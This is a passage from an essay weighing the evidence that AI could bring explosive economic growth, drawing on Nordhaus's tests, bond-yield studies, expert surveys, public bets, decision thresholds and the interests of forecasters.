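In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in US data. If machines were becoming good substitutes for labour, capital's share of income should be rising, the capital stock should be growing faster than output, and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software within capital were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity would be roughly a century away.

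Those tests are good at showing that an acceleration hasn't started yet, but much worse at showing that one won't start later, because they extend existing trends. For example, someone who ran them in 1750 would probably not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

Newer evidence counts only slightly against explosive growth. Karger and colleagues, reviewing the studies available by early 2026, write that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but that its effect on the whole economy is hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations. Effects this hard to detect in 2026 might be 80% likely if explosive growth were coming in the late 2030s, and perhaps 95% likely if it weren't coming at all. That is a Bayes factor of 0.84, which would lower the probability of explosive growth from 11% to 9%. The same finding in 2035 would be much stronger evidence against it.

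### What interest rates can tell us

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be better evidence than anyone's essay. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest model

*r* = *d* + gamma × *g*

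where *r* is the real interest rate, *d* is how much people discount the future and *g* is expected growth. With *d* at 1% and a gamma of 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

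Later research has made this test harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

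The simple model predicts the opposite. Taken literally, it implies that the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Those would be odd responses to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a lot, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

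Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens in such models because the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to get poorer.

If good news about AI can push rates either way, low rates are only weak evidence that investors expect nothing dramatic. The study of model releases suggests that investors take AI seriously enough to reprice bonds with no direct connection to it, but it can't show what they expect to happen.

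### Surveys and bets

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast was US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030.

| Group | Growth in the late 2040s, all things considered | Growth in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 |
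|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Even the AI experts' median growth forecast is far below 30%. But a median is a poor guide to an unlikely outcome, since someone who gives explosive growth a 10% chance can still have a median forecast of 3%. Respondents also gave a figure that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. For the rapid scenario, the median economist's answer was 7%. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, so it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to their chance of growth above 7%. Rapid progress after 2030 could add more.

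Fewer than 3% of the invited experts ended up in the final sample, and they were willing to spend about eight hours on a survey. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists to match the invited group by experience and region, which can't correct for differences in interest or opinion. The larger worry is that respondents may rely on precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an article about the survey, reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. The steady-growth prior rests on the same reasoning, so the survey isn't fully separate evidence for a reader who already started from a low prior.

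Bets at least make people pay for being wrong. In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the larger stake, bet $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

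At odds of four to one, each side breaks even if fast growth has a 20% probability. But money would be worth less to a winner in a country that had suddenly become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much then, the break-even probability for someone betting on fast growth would be 33%. So accepting those odds suggests a fairly strong belief in fast growth, unless the person had other reasons to bet, such as publicity. MacAskill partly avoids the problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

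Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine. That seems right, because a bet is good evidence that people mean what they say, even if it is poor evidence that they are right. If Moll wins, it will show that growth didn't explode by 2033, which is also what many people who expect an eventual explosion predict.

A longer bet might be more useful. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that runs to 2043. Its conditions cover world output and world energy use, each 30% above its previous peak. An industrial explosion that barely appeared in GDP could still meet the energy condition.

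### Why a vast payoff doesn't rescue a weak claim

If we weigh outcomes by multiplying their probabilities by their payoffs, even a one in a million chance of an infinite return outweighs any finite loss, so the exact probability hardly matters. Philosophers call the problem with this reasoning Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back an astronomically larger reward tomorrow. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal reasons this way, some offer will be large enough to make him hand over the wallet.

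The problem is worse if the return could be infinite. Every plan, even giving all one's money to a rival, has some tiny chance of leading to an infinite return, so all plans have the same infinite expected value and the calculation can't help anyone choose.

Output has a physical ceiling, so the returns can't be infinite. If we used only the sunlight that reaches Earth, output could rise about 6,700-fold. A one in a million chance of reaching that level is worth less than 1% of today's output, even to someone who values every extra dollar equally. It is worth almost nothing to someone with a gamma of 2, because their utility has an upper limit.

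It also makes sense to trust promises less as they get bigger, because anyone can make a promise bigger without effort. A promise of a trillion dollars is ten times as valuable as a promise of a hundred billion only if the evidence for both is equally good.

Still, following expected value has serious defenders, and refusing to follow it creates problems of its own. Suppose someone offers to make a possible gain ten times as large if you accept a relative reduction of 0.1% in your chance of getting it. That looks like an excellent trade. But if you start with a guaranteed gain and make 10,000 such trades, you end up with a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably large one. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse one of the trades along the way, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the gamble for reasons like these. I find a limit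 on utility easier to believe, at least for one person's wealth, but every solution so far has some strange consequence.

None of this applies to a probability of 5%. People insure their houses against much less likely fires, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging.

### Different decisions need different amounts of evidence

Suppose an action costs *c* if the claim is false and brings a net benefit *b* if it is true. It is worth taking when the probability of the claim is above

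*c* / (*b* + *c*)

A government might require the owners of the largest data centres to report who controls them. If this cost $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm in an industrial explosion, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of such an explosion exceeded 0.1%. Someone who started at 0.1% and saw evidence for an explosion with a Bayes factor of 50 would raise their estimate to about 5%, and so should support the requirement.

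A five-year ban on training more capable AI needs much stronger evidence. If it gave up $5 trillion of benefits and would prevent $10 trillion of harm, the threshold would be 33%. These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If explosive growth came with a risk of extinction, and the ban cut that risk by ten percentage points, the benefit to Americans would be about $340 trillion at the value Jones uses for a life. The threshold would then fall to about 1.4%. So the disagreement over a ban is also about how dangerous AI is and whether a ban would work, and neither question can be settled with evidence about growth rates.

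An investor has a different problem, because the price already reflects other people's beliefs. Suppose a share is worth $100 if AI is an ordinary technology and $1,000 if growth explodes. It is worth $145 to someone who gives the explosion a 5% chance. If the market price is $190, which implies a 10% chance, that person should sell, even though the possible gain is large. Someone who gives the explosion only a 1% chance should still buy the share if its price is $90.

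Waiting for better evidence is often sensible when a decision can't be reversed. But GDP figures could miss the early years of an industrial explosion, so governments that want to wait need signals that appear earlier.

### Interested speakers

Many of the boldest forecasts come from people who would profit if others believed them. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. They also quote a researcher at the company who advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports another bold forecast, from Anthropic's Jack Clark, for what it calls "singularity-like conditions".

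AI executives' predictions of explosive growth are weak evidence for it. If an executive would predict explosive growth with 90% probability if it were coming and 60% if it weren't, the prediction has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which would raise the probability of explosive growth from 2% to about 3%. Amodei seems aware of the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he explains that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

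In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema in December 2025, O'Sullivan argues more broadly that talk of superintelligence gives power to the people who build AI. He says it presents them as the only ones who can protect humanity, justifies enormous valuations, and draws attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He also notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

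Much of this is persuasive as a description of who benefits. It is a good reason to ignore a founder's confidence, and the failed predictions are a good reason to distrust predicted dates. But a claim that is useful to powerful people can still be true. The talk is also not only for show, since OpenAI's founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship" in private emails in 2017, long before they had a product to sell or a large valuation to defend. O'Sullivan could correctly answer that sincere believers also gain power from their beliefs.

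Some economists also have ties to AI companies. Jones moved to Anthropic, and Korinek and colleagues wrote scenarios for its institute. It isn't obvious which way such ties should bias their forecasts, because high growth forecasts attract investors, while low ones calm voters who fear for their jobs. Readers can at least change the settings in the institute's model, so they don't have to take its results on trust.

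Coefficient Giving, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI, employs Binder, published Davidson's report under its former name, and paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. The survey is a little more credible because its forecasts were modest, when a funder worried about transformative AI might be expected to welcome dramatic ones. Sceptics have interests too. Moll stands to lose $40,000 if growth explodes, and an economist who has taught for decades that growth is steady would not want to be proved wrong in public.

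People's employers are a poor guide to their opinions. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) describes a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, but Weyl said that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years in the form of people acting collectively, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

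### What should change a fair reader's mind

If seeing something would raise your confidence in a claim, then failing to see it must lower your confidence, at least slightly. Suppose someone who expects explosive growth by 2040 thinks there is a 70% chance that, by 2032, a robot factory will have run for a year with almost no human work, even on repairs. A sceptic thinks the chance is 5%. Seeing such a factory would then be evidence with a Bayes factor of 14, enough to raise the probability of explosive growth from 11% to 63%. Not seeing one would have a factor of about 0.32 and lower the probability from 11% to 4%.

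These observations would be informative in a similar way:

| What to watch | More likely if growth will explode | More likely if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| AI research once AI does nearly all of it | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, without more chips | Doublings take longer, although AI does the work |
| Robots | Prices fall towards $30,000 and repairs need few people | AI can do any remote job, but robots still need constant human attention |
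| Heavy industry | Machinery and metals become several times as large a share of output | Almost all new investment goes into data centres |
| Energy | World energy use grows by 10% a year or more | Energy use grows at its usual pace for years after AI can do most work |
| Productivity | US output per hour grows by more than 5% a year for several years | It stays near 2% although most firms use AI heavily |

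The energy and heavy industry rows matter most to anyone who agrees with Binder that physical output can grow much faster than GDP. Evidence in the productivity row would convince more economists, but probably later.

Evidence about who gets the gains is separate from evidence about how fast the economy grows. If AI did all the research but open-weight models stayed about three months behind the best models, owners of AI companies would have less reason to expect a lasting fortune, even in an economy that doubled every year. If the best companies stopped selling their best models and moved years ahead, we would have reason to worry about their power at any growth rate.

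A new benchmark record, a higher share price or a new prediction from a founder is very weak evidence that the returns from advanced AI could be unbounded, because we would expect all of these even if AI were just a very good product.
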